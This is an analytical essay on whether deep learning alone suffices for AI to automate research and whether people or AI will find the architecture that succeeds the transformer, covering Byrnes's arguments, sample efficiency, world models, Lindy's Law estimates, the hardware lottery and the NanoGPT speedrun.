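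Byrnes has a second argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The design of the entire brain has to fit into the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans used that brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped anyone on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which LLMs lack. He thinks developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

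This is good evidence that a general learner doesn't need a separately designed part for every skill, but weaker evidence that the design is simple enough to find soon. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes. Even if only 1% of that describes how the brain learns, it would be 7.5 megabytes, far more than the code needed to train a basic LLM. The cortex also shows only that one route to general learning exists, and AI could take a different one.

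In his discussion of the cortex, Byrnes says outright that he won't argue that LLMs fall short. His support for his other claims varies considerably.

| Claim in *Foom & Doom 1* | Support |
|---|---|
| A much better learning algorithm exists | Argued, from the cortex and the genome |
| LLMs will never become superintelligent | Stated, not argued |
| Training to human level needs about one gaming GPU | Stated; he refers readers to another essay |
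| 0 to 30 person-years of research lie between the first impressive result and superintelligence | Argued |
| AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away | A guess, with brief reasons |

Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s, data-centre chips that each perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, could do that in about 23 days at full speed. He expects researchers to have at least that many H100s, and thinks a single gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, might take many months.

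Byrnes bases the figure of 0 to 30 person-years on a difference between imitation and other kinds of learning. LLMs became useful early because they copied human text. A system that doesn't copy has to reach human-level understanding before it impresses anyone who already has an LLM, and Byrnes argues that most of the research is over by then. He compares this to AlphaZero, which in his view was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled player but then took little extra work to make far better than any human. Developers could also give the new system more neurons, run it faster and let copies of it share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail of how the brain works, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Byrnes reads AI 2027 as assuming that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

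In a long comment on the essay, Greenblatt objected that inefficient versions of brain-like AI would come first. He argued that companies would build one even if it needed 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, perhaps combining it with an LLM. He also estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, which is more than a trivial increase. He noted that LLMs also have a simple core, most of which could be explained in 30 pages, but still took years of work. In July 2026 Byrnes replied to this kind of comparison that the long series of improvements to LLMs, as far as it is real, came from their dependence on data and computation, and that he expects brain-like AI to depend much less on both.

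Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, since new technologies usually work badly before they work well, and Byrnes gives no example of a learning system that skipped the first stage. But they are arguing about how fast a new paradigm would develop. Byrnes could be wrong about the gaming GPU and the 30 person-years and still be right that LLMs lack the kind of learning that research requires. Evidence on that point has to come from what LLMs do badly.

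### Learning stops after training

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. Tworek describes two ways it can still learn and finds both inadequate. In the first, in-context learning, the user adds new information to the text the model reads, and the model draws on it for the rest of the conversation. This works immediately, but the text can hold only a limited amount, and the model loses whatever the software later deletes or compresses. In the second, fine-tuning, engineers train the weights further on new data. This takes many examples and can damage abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

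A scientist, by contrast, may spend three years on a problem and end up thinking about it in terms she didn't have at the start. 机器之心 reports that Tworek wants to build the rule for learning into the architecture, so that a deployed model can select what to keep and turn it into a lasting change. He hasn't shown a system that does this.

Some writers think no breakthrough is needed. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that long contexts and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but acknowledges that the training loop it sketches is untested. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research suggesting that methods for updating the weights may be closer than people assume.

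Byrnes doubts that a model could learn by imitation how to keep learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he describes a teenager who starts with a first course in number theory and, many years later, understands some of the most advanced mathematics. Her adult notes would baffle her younger self. A model with fixed weights, given only her early notes, would have to do years of learning inside its context to write the later ones. Engineers could instead write a loop that collects new data and runs gradient descent on the model. Byrnes grants in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that such a setup might exist, but the learning would then come from the loop rather than from imitation.

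That distinction matters for Tworek's view of LLMs, but it doesn't help him argue that deep learning is insufficient. A network that keeps updating its weights by gradient descent is plainly still deep learning, so his complaint counts against deep learning only if every such network fails. The complaint is also weaker if AI systems take over the retraining. Tworek objects that the laboratory currently does the learning, not the model, but he also wants Core Automation to be the most automated AI laboratory in the world. If that worked, the model and the laboratory would together form a system that learns.

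### The need for data

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of word fragments, on the order of 100,000 times as many. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 13,300 years, but a person can become competitive in less than one. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel attributes most recent progress to more and better data and says it is unclear whether models now learn much more from each example.

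Part of the difference comes from an unfair comparison, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues. People who learn to drive in 30 hours have already spent about 18 years learning how objects move. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much such knowledge helps. In a simple video game, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders and turned gravity sideways. When they masked the main visual cues together, people's completion times rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Losing most of those cues barely affected a reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller game, because it had never relied on them.

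Children see, hear and touch things as well as listen to words, and by the same post's estimate, this sensory data may match or exceed an LLM's training data in quantity. Byrnes replied that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else except where the missing sense directly matters. The writer Gwern makes a similar point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. If most of the human advantage came from the senses, losing the richest of them should reduce intelligence much more than it does.

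Another explanation is size. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, and a bigger network needs less data to reach the same error. Researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for this in 2022, in work known as Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text and E is the error that no model can remove. They estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Computation is proportional to N × D, and in a model that makes the best use of it, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2* gives a similar figure, a tenfold saving, and compares it with a gap of between 1,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold.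 Unless the formula breaks down for very large networks, size explains only a small part of the gap.

Inefficient training can also explain some of the gap between how much language children and models need. The BabyLM Challenge caps its entrants' training text at 100 million words. Attempts to copy the order in which children learn, from simple material to hard, mostly failed. But *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reported that the winning models beat some trained on trillions of words, which shows that ordinary deep learning had been wasting a lot of data. The tests covered grammar and basic language understanding, however, and no model trained on only 100 million words can do graduate mathematics.

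Other experiments got more out of the same text while still using gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, then added them to the training data. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. The network then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Gwern speculates that much larger networks, also trained by gradient descent but with unusually big and noisy steps, might learn as efficiently as people.

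EfficientZero V2, a system descended from MuZero, beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari video games after two hours of play in each, though it still did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward. It learns quickly by planning with a learned model of the game and reusing old experience. Byrnes doesn't think such systems close the gap with human learning. If a program needs only 100 real games but simulates 40 million, he still considers the 40 million an important fact about how it learns.

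He also gives a fairer version of the driving example, in which a general learning program spends 18 years' worth of time in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then gets 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that no existing program could then drive, or companies would have used it instead of doing the far harder work of building self-driving cars. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts about a 60% chance on a much larger EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving, and also concedes that some ideas are missing. Two years of driving is far less than Waymo's 200 million miles, but hundreds of times more than 30 hours.

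Deep learning is less wasteful with data than the raw numbers suggest, but the known corrections don't explain the whole gap. The remaining gap matters most for research in fields where examples are hard to get. An AI can generate a million small programs to learn from, but it has far fewer examples of successful new architectures.

### World models

A world model predicts the consequences of an action. LeCun and others think LLMs plan badly because they model text rather than the world it describes.

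The evidence on whether LLM-like systems learn accurate models of the world is mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. A later group trained transformers on driving directions in New York until their directions were almost flawless, but the map implicit in the models contained impossible streets. A model can thus give good answers based on an inaccurate picture of the world, but those answers would go wrong as soon as a road was closed.

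World models, which are built to predict the world, also have limits. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into an interactive scene, but an AI agent can use the scene for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. The head of Odyssey, which also builds world models, told Transformer that current general-purpose ones are roughly where language models were with GPT-2. World models also need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text.

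Dreamer 4 is the best evidence that deep learning can supply what LeCun says is missing. In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a large transformer on 2,500 hours of video from the game Minecraft. The transformer learned to predict how the game would respond to a player, and an agent then practised inside those predictions without playing the real game. The agent learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in a row, and did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The transformer needed a record of the player's key presses for only 100 of the hours to learn most of what a full record would have taught it.

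LeCun can fairly count this as support for learning world models, but it doesn't support abandoning deep learning, or even the transformer. Minecraft is also far simpler than a laboratory, and nobody has built a world model that covers most of what a researcher deals with.

Being able to predict experimental results may matter less in AI research than in other sciences, because an AI system can often just run the experiment. It still matters when the experiment costs $100 million. A researcher who could predict the outcome of a large training run without paying for it would have much of what people call research taste.

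### Long tasks

LLMs still lose their way in long projects more often than capable people do. Anil blames part of this on the depth of their computation. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, from a few dozen to about a hundred, before the model produces the next word fragment. Reasoning models get around this limit because every fragment they write allows another pass through the layers. Anil regards this as a slow and inefficient workaround for a weak architecture. But the workaround works, so his complaint shows that a better architecture would be more efficient, not that a transformer can't do the job.

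The obvious reply to the complaint about reliability is METR's finding that the time horizon rose from minutes to at least 16 hours in three years. Byrnes accepts that training with verifiable rewards brought much of the recent gain but disagrees about what it taught the models. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model trained only to imitate text gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1^20, or one in 10^20. If practice raises the figure for each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%. The model then appears to have gained a new ability, although it could already take each step some of the time.

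Research from 2025 gives this picture some support. Yue and colleagues found that when a model trained with verifiable rewards could solve a problem, the version without that training could usually solve it too, given up to about 1,000 attempts. But Liu and colleagues reported that on some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed however often it tried. Byrnes isn't convinced that this result shows new methods of solution, for the reason in the example above. He also warns that all these experiments used open models that are now out of date.

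One reader asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their training computation on reinforcement learning if it contributed so little. Byrnes answered that the change to the model is small but improves exactly what companies care about. He is probably right that most of an LLM's knowledge comes from imitation. The implications for research are less clear, because human scientists also use mostly known steps, and choosing the right 20 steps in the right order can amount to a discovery.

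### Why has nobody found it?

A far better way to learn would make so much money that one would expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that this is usually a good argument, because technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear suddenly, years after they first became possible. But he offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem with a $1 million prize and no accepted proof when he wrote, and to causal inference, which confused scientists for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

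The suitcase is a poor comparison because few people had been trying hard to improve it. Pearl's case is closer, since many able people had worked on the problem and the answer was simple in hindsight. It shows that a simple answer can remain hidden for a long time, but it gives no reason to think this one will be found soon.

Neuroscience raises the same difficulty. As Byrnes himself stresses, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the brain without finding its learning algorithm. Brains plainly learn, so this failure is no reason to doubt that the algorithm exists, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone will find it within a few years. Byrnes replies that fields can move quickly once they start to work. Deep learning was a backwater until 2012, and it took five years to get from the first LLMs to GPT-4. Judging by the state of the research, he thought in 2025 that a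 breakthrough was unlikely in fewer than 5 years, and he didn't rule out more than 25. His range runs from 2030 to 2050, so if he is wrong about the limits of LLMs, they would have many years to reach research dominance first.

Another reply is that a new paradigm would be just another variety of machine learning. Byrnes objects to the word "just", because two learning algorithms can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same amount of computation. Whether deep learning alone would be enough depends on whether the new algorithm would still be deep learning. The brain almost certainly doesn't use the form of gradient descent that engineers use, but an engineer who understood the cortex might well reproduce its behaviour with gradient descent, because that suits the available chips. In that case, Byrnes would be right about LLMs, but deep learning would still have been enough.

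### What the critics' view predicts

Byrnes says he finds it hard to turn his view into forecasts. In 2026 he still thought there was a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do over long periods and LLMs never will, and he again said he was not defending the claim, only stating it. He is confident that LLMs won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but that prediction is too remote to help anyone choose between the two views soon.

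If LLMs depend mainly on imitation, then in the nearer term they should stay strongest where they have both human examples to copy and automatic checks to practise on, as in debugging software. They should improve much less where they have neither. The sufficiency claim is true only if LLMs catch up in those weak areas, at least the ones that matter for research. Byrnes knew of no LLM that had used practice against an automatic check alone to master a subject far from anything people had thought about. A clear case would be strong evidence against his view.

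The two views also differ on what will happen inside AI companies. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain useful tools, like search engines and programming libraries, so people would still supply the ideas even if machines wrote all the code. If deep learning alone is sufficient, people should do a shrinking share of both choosing research directions and carrying them out.

The two views differ most over where superintelligence would come from. If deep learning is enough, it should come from the companies with the largest data centres, after years of publicly visible gains in benchmark scores. Byrnes expects it to come from a small group with a few chips, working on a method that almost nobody uses because LLMs do everything better. He forecasts that LLMs will keep that lead until two years or less before superintelligence, and perhaps until the same week.

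## The view that humans may never find the next architecture

Byrnes expects people to find the successor to the LLM. Supporters of the order claim expect AI to find it first, in which case the transformer may be the last major architecture that humans invent. Four different arguments lead to the conclusion that people won't find the next one:

- AI may become better than people at research before people have had time to find a successor.
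- The transformer works so well, and suits today's chips so well, that few researchers look for anything else.
- There may be too many possible designs for people to search.
- No much better architecture may exist.

The argument about time is the strongest because it could hold even if human researchers did everything right. It is also the easiest to quantify, though only roughly.

### How long people might take

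Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimates when the next major invention will arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important invention in about nine more years. He dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a wait of 16 years for an invention as important as deep learning.

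The formula behind this is short. Suppose T years separate the transformer from its successor, and t0 of them have already passed. If nothing makes today a special moment, today could equally well be any point in the interval, so the fraction t0/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within t more years if T is less than t0 + t, which means that the fraction is greater than t0/(t0 + t). The chance of that is

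P(found within t years) = 1 − t0/(t0 + t) = t/(t0 + t)

The chance is 50% when t equals t0 and 25% when t is a third of t0. Alexander therefore estimates a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years, and the same chance of something as big as deep learning within about five.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) recounts how the physicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969. He predicted that the wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. He later tried the method on the 44 Broadway plays running when his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range he had given a 95% chance. But such ranges are very wide. For the transformer, the 95% range for the remaining wait is about 12 weeks to 351 years.

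The answer also depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning models, which are only two years old. If they count, the estimated chance of another paradigm within three years is 60%. The chance falls to 25% for an advance as big as the transformer and 16% for one as big as deep learning.

### When AI might take over research

Judging which will come first also requires a date when AI becomes better than people at research. Two published dates are for related but different milestones.

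The first comes from OpenAI, which hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. This is a company's target, so it is likely to be optimistic. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, the skills an automated researcher would need most.

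In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update shortened the project's timelines slightly. The automated coder milestone covers only software engineering, so an AI could reach it without ever having a good idea for an architecture, and research dominance would come later.

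Neither milestone is quite research dominance, so the dates in the table below are only examples. The 2029 row assumes an automated coder in mid-2028 and research dominance a little over a year later. The last two rows assume much slower progress. Each entry is the chance that people find a new paradigm of the given size before AI reaches research dominance.

| AI takes over research | As big as reasoning models (t0 = 2) | As big as the transformer (t0 = 9) | As big as deep learning (t0 = 16) |
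|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (1.5 years) | 43% | 14% | 9% |
| Late 2029 (3 years) | 60% | 25% | 16% |
| Late 2032 (6 years) | 75% | 40% | 27% |
| 2050 (24 years) | 92% | 73% | 60% |

Someone who expects automated research in 2028 should think AI is much more likely than people to find the next advance as big as the transformer, but someone who doesn't expect it until 2050 should think people are more likely to find even a successor to deep learning itself.

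Few people should feel sure of any one date for transformative AI, and Ord's "Broad Timelines" argues for a very broad probability distribution over when it will arrive. If the 2028, 2032 and 2050 dates are equally likely, people have a 42% chance of finding the transformer's successor first. Using the average wait of 10.5 years would give 54%, which is too high because each extra year adds less to people's chances than the one before.

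The table also simplifies the race by assuming that AI offers no competition until it achieves research dominance and is certain to win afterwards. An automated search might find a better architecture earlier, which would lower people's chances of finding it first.

### How good is the estimate?

Alexander's formula uses a single number and ignores everything else known about AI research. He defends this approach in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he applies the rule, Lindy's Law, to AI progress in general. If the present trend is seven years old, he calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. He agrees that a good model of the process would be better, but he thinks that anyone without one should start from Lindy's Law, and that those who reject it should say what they would use instead.

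This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a starting point, but Ord warns that Gott's version depends on "knowing exactly nothing" about the thing being predicted. He uses human lifespans to show what goes wrong when we do know something. If we predicted that everyone would live as long again as they already had, half of the predictions would be too high and half too low, so the rule would be well calibrated in that sense. But it would also mean predicting ten more years for a 10-year-old and another 80 for an 80-year-old.

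Lindy's Law also has more than one version, and nothing about AI gives us a reason to prefer one over the others. Alexander's version sets the median wait equal to the time already passed. Another sets the mean wait equal to that time, which makes the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years 1 − (9/12)², or 44%. In a third version, which Ord takes from Nassim Taleb, a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random, and the thing ends when its robustness falls too low. That makes the chance 1 − (9/12)^0.5, or 13%.

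Another approach is to count past inventions. Alexander lists four landmarks since 2010, or one every four years. At a constant rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/4), or about 53%. But that count includes reasoning models and human feedback, so it is little help in estimating how long it would take to find another architecture like the transformer.

The best reason to adjust the estimate is that far more people and money now go into AI research. Alexander expects good ideas to become harder to find, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out. Since AI research has grown unusually fast, he treats his formula as an upper bound on the wait.

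One can include this growth by measuring the wait in research effort instead of years. If effort grows by a factor g each year, the formula becomes

P = (g^t − 1)/(g^t − g^(−t0))

If effort grows by 20% a year, g is 1.2, and the chance that people find the transformer's successor within three years nearly doubles, from 25% to 47%. The chance that they find it by March 2028 rises from 14% to 28%. The 20% is only an example, and the formula assumes that each unit of effort is as likely to succeed as the last.

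Thousands of new researchers may do little to shorten the wait for the transformer's successor if they all work on improving the transformer instead of looking for a replacement.

### Success capture and the hardware lottery

Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, thinks the transformer works so well that almost everyone makes small changes to it instead of looking for something better. He calls this "success capture". In a talk reported by VentureBeat, Jones, now chief technology officer of the Tokyo startup Sakana AI, said that the influx of money and talent into AI had made research narrower. He said researchers doing standard work have to assume that three or four other groups have the same idea, so they rush out their papers and avoid risks. He added that investors want returns, and doubted that new recruits on million-dollar salaries feel free to try wild ideas.

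He said the transformer came from conversations over lunch in a group that had no pressure from management. Sakana tries to work the same way. It gave one employee a week to explore the idea of synchronising artificial neurons, as the brain does with real ones. The result, the continuous thought machine, earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Jones compares the present with the years just before 2017, when researchers kept adjusting recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The transformer then made most of that work irrelevant. The comparison is a good warning about wasted effort but poor evidence that people can't find the next architecture, because recurrent networks dominated the field too and people still found the transformer. Investors have also become more willing to take risks since his talk, as the billion-dollar sums raised by LeCun and Silver show.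 Jones told MUFG, a Japanese financial group, that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and that a breakthrough would simply be a more efficient way forward. He is looking for such a breakthrough, so he presumably thinks people could find it.

Chips can hold back a good idea even if somebody is working on it. The title of Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) refers to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

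Deep learning lost this lottery for decades. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects a network's error, to 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice by 1988. But ordinary processors of the time handled instructions one after another and often had to wait for data from memory, so they were very slow at multiplying the large matrices that deep networks use. Deep networks took off only after researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

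Today's chips favour deep learning, which puts ideas that need other operations at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, were designed to recognise rotated objects and track how parts fit into wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on the graphics chips and AI accelerators that other networks use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by refining it over several steps. This method might eventually prove better than the transformer, but chip designers have little reason to support it yet.

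Hooker put the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and the development time at two to three years. A large AI company could now afford that, but the delay could matter. A chip project started in late 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2029, after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

An AI that invented an unusual architecture would need new chips just as much as a person would. It would also have learned which ideas look promising from papers mostly about transformers. Success capture and the hardware lottery therefore support the order claim only if they slow people down more than AI. They might, because an AI system has no career to protect, and a company could cheaply set a thousand copies to work on unfashionable ideas.

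Hooker's history is also a reason to doubt the order claim. The main ideas of deep learning existed long before the field accepted them, so the next architecture could already exist in a paper that almost nobody has read. Alexander similarly expects companies to try proposals they already have once scaling stops working. If one of those human proposals succeeds, people will have found the next paradigm before AI began looking for it.

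### Are there too many designs for people to search?

Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, of Nvidia and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes this argument about computer chip design. He writes on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that people have tried only a tiny part of an essentially unlimited range of designs. Chips used to improve anyway because transistors kept shrinking, but that shrinking has slowed. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), he compares the situation to chess before AlphaZero.

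Sankaralingam tested a system of LLMs called the Gauntlet on problems from 85 recent research papers. He reports that it produced workable designs in 95% of 475 runs, each taking 10 to 20 minutes. About half the time, it found the same solution as the original paper. In most other cases, it found a different one that he considers valid.

These results are impressive by his account, but the problems came from the papers. Sankaralingam himself expects choosing the right problem to become the scarce skill once machines can produce solutions easily. He also thinks testing ideas is now a bigger obstacle than having them. Engineers can simulate many chip designs quickly, but researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture will beat the transformer, because a design that performs better at a small scale can perform worse at a large one.

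The size of the search space doesn't favour AI by itself. If an architecture involves 20 choices with five options each, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible designs. A human team that tests 1,000 of them has covered one in 95 billion, and an AI that tests a million has covered one in 95 million. With so little covered, both have to guess where to look. People guessed well enough to find the transformer. The number of designs is a reason to expect AI to win only if AI can make better guesses or test them with far fewer resources.

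### What if nothing much better exists?

If the transformer is already close to the best possible design, neither people nor AI will ever find a much better one. Past experience gives some reason to doubt that it is. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a 2020 study of scaling laws found different curves for transformers and for LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. Changing the architecture therefore changed how much a model gained from extra computation, and another change could do the same.

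Progress can also stop because nobody wants to pay for the next step. Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, each faster than the last. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because governments and companies had too little reason to develop anything faster. AI companies could likewise decide that transformers are good enough. That seems unlikely while they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computation, because an architecture that did the same work for half the cost would be very valuable.

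### Who would get the credit?

Even if a successor appears next year, people may disagree about who found it. Byrnes expects LLMs to help, but only in the way that PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks), arXiv and Google already do. He would credit the discovery to the researcher who had the main idea, even if LLM agents wrote all the code. He also says he isn't sure he would care if LLMs found the new paradigm themselves, because he worries mainly about what happens afterwards.

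A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the new algorithm might not come from a research project. Byrnes had distinguished between designing a learning algorithm through research and finding one by blind search, and said that every large-scale learning algorithm so far had come from research. The commenter agreed about the past, but evolution did find the brain's algorithm. The commenter thought something similar could emerge inside a much larger LLM during reinforcement learning, and that this was about as plausible as humans discovering the algorithm.

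A new learning algorithm that arose inside a network during training would be a discovery by AI, though an odd one. People would have designed the training without knowing what it would produce, and at first they might not notice that the model had a new way to learn. They would have to work out what the network was doing before they could describe the algorithm or use it elsewhere. Such a discovery would also support the sufficiency claim, because deep learning would have produced its own successor. No one has seen a general learning algorithm arise this way, and evolution had far more time and trials than any training run.

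People and AI are already developing some research ideas together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls humans "still central to AI development". According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same findings, the company's researchers attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Those who worked on safety and later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. But researchers on the initial training had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

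Official credit won't settle whether a human or an AI found the next architecture. According to *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI says it will not claim scientific credit for discoveries by its models. Outside researchers who explain the results in their own papers will get credit for those papers. If OpenAI treated a new architecture the same way, a person could be credited for a paper explaining an architecture that a model had found.

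A better test is to ask who supplied the idea that made the design work, and whether the other side contributed more than labour.

| What happens | Who found the architecture |
|---|---|
| A researcher has the main idea, and AI agents write the code and run the tests | People |
| A researcher asks for a replacement for attention, and agents propose and test one that works | AI |
| A better way to learn emerges inside an LLM during training | AI |
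| AI revives a neglected human design and finds the change that makes it work | Both |

In the second case, the researcher arguably deserves some credit for choosing the question, but only a little, because everyone in the field already wants to find something better than the transformer. The researcher would deserve much more credit for pointing the agents to an unpopular idea and explaining why it should work.

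Many discoveries in the next few years may belong in the last row. A strict supporter of the order claim could say that AI beat people to a discovery if it supplied an essential idea. Byrnes could say that a person made the same discovery using a very good tool.

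## Whether AI progress comes from many small steps or a few large ones

AI agents can already find small ways to speed up the training of other AI systems. If past progress came mostly from small improvements, agents that find thousands of them could sustain it with little human help. If it came from a few large advances, the agents might run out of small improvements and stall until somebody made the next large advance. The history therefore matters for both the sufficiency claim, which requires inventions to keep arriving at the old rate, and the order claim, which requires AI to make a large invention before people do.

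### Airplanes, carriages and transformers

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that LLMs would remain useful tools and that no known way of improving them would lead to AGI. He expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. His March 2025 claim that LLMs were still as bad as GPT-3.5 at staying on course through complex tasks has held up poorly, since METR's time horizon has reached at least 16 hours. The most useful argument in the comments under his post was about how technology advances in general, so it doesn't depend on his view of LLMs.

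One reader suggested that small improvements to LLMs might add up to AGI, as small mutations added up to human intelligence. Ruthenis answered that evolution can get from any organism to any other through small changes in DNA, with every organism along the way surviving, and that gradient descent can do something similar for programs through small changes in a network's weights. He argued that inventors have no such path between technologies, since nobody got to the airplane by gradually improving carriages or to the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. His example from AI was the move from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, to transformers.

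Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that progress can be steady without a continuous path between designs, as long as there are many separate sources of improvement and each is small once people have used up the easy ones. He pointed to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which 21 innovations had made training a small language model 15 times faster.

Ruthenis later withdrew the point about continuous paths. He argued instead that today's best technology can often be traced back through a series of small improvements, but the earlier versions may not have been the best technology of their time. For example, horses were the best personal transport before cars, but cars were not developed by improving horses. He expects AGI to come from some line of research that is now out of favour, and to look gradual only in hindsight.

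### What the speedrun measures

Contestants in the speedrun try to set the record for the fastest training of a model to an error of 3.28. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and they train it on a fixed collection of web text using eight H100 chips.

If 21 innovations together made training 15 times faster, the average one made it about 14% faster (15^(1/21) ≈ 1.14). The contestants found these gains in almost every part of the system, including the optimizer, the attention layers and the precision of the arithmetic. One record came from just installing a newer version of PyTorch. The 15-fold gain took about eight months. The record then fell by another fifth, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes, although some observers had thought the contest was essentially finished.

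*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the computation needed to train a model like GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since the original in 2019, or roughly 30 in all. Changes to the architecture contributed the most, but these were details such as activation functions and extra connections between layers, and all of them kept the transformer. Most records in the contest beat the previous one by a modest amount. Because people have documented every step, METR (2026) uses the contest to compare what AI agents contribute with what humans have contributed over time.

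The speedrun is good evidence that small improvements can add up to a lot, and for longer than people expect. But the contestants start with a transformer, and the rules fix the data and, roughly, the size of the model. A design that wins only with a hundred times the computation would never set a record. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has also said that some of the winning tricks probably won't work in larger models. A sceptic can accept the whole record and still argue that any field advances by small steps after somebody has solved its central problem. To answer the sceptic, one would have to show that small improvements could have led from the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, to the transformer.

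### What was new in 2017

They came closer to doing that than Ruthenis's example suggests. Fully connected networks are a strange starting point, because decades of other designs separate them from the transformer, and several of the transformer's parts already existed when it was introduced in 2017.

| Part | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | Lets a translation network look back at every word of the source sentence and decide which ones matter for the next word |
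| Skip connections | 2015 | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable |
| Self-attention | Between 2014 and 2017 | Lets each word in a text draw on the other words in the same text |
| Multi-head, scaled attention | 2017 | Runs several attention calculations side by side and keeps their scores in a workable range |
| No recurrence | 2017 | Removes the word-by-word reading that attention had until then assisted |

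Self-attention works as follows. For each word i, the network uses trained weights to compute three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of word i with the key of every word j and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

share(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The new representation of word i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. The 2017 paper added the division by √d. Without it, long lists produce scores so large that one word gets nearly the whole share, which leaves gradient descent with almost no slope to follow.

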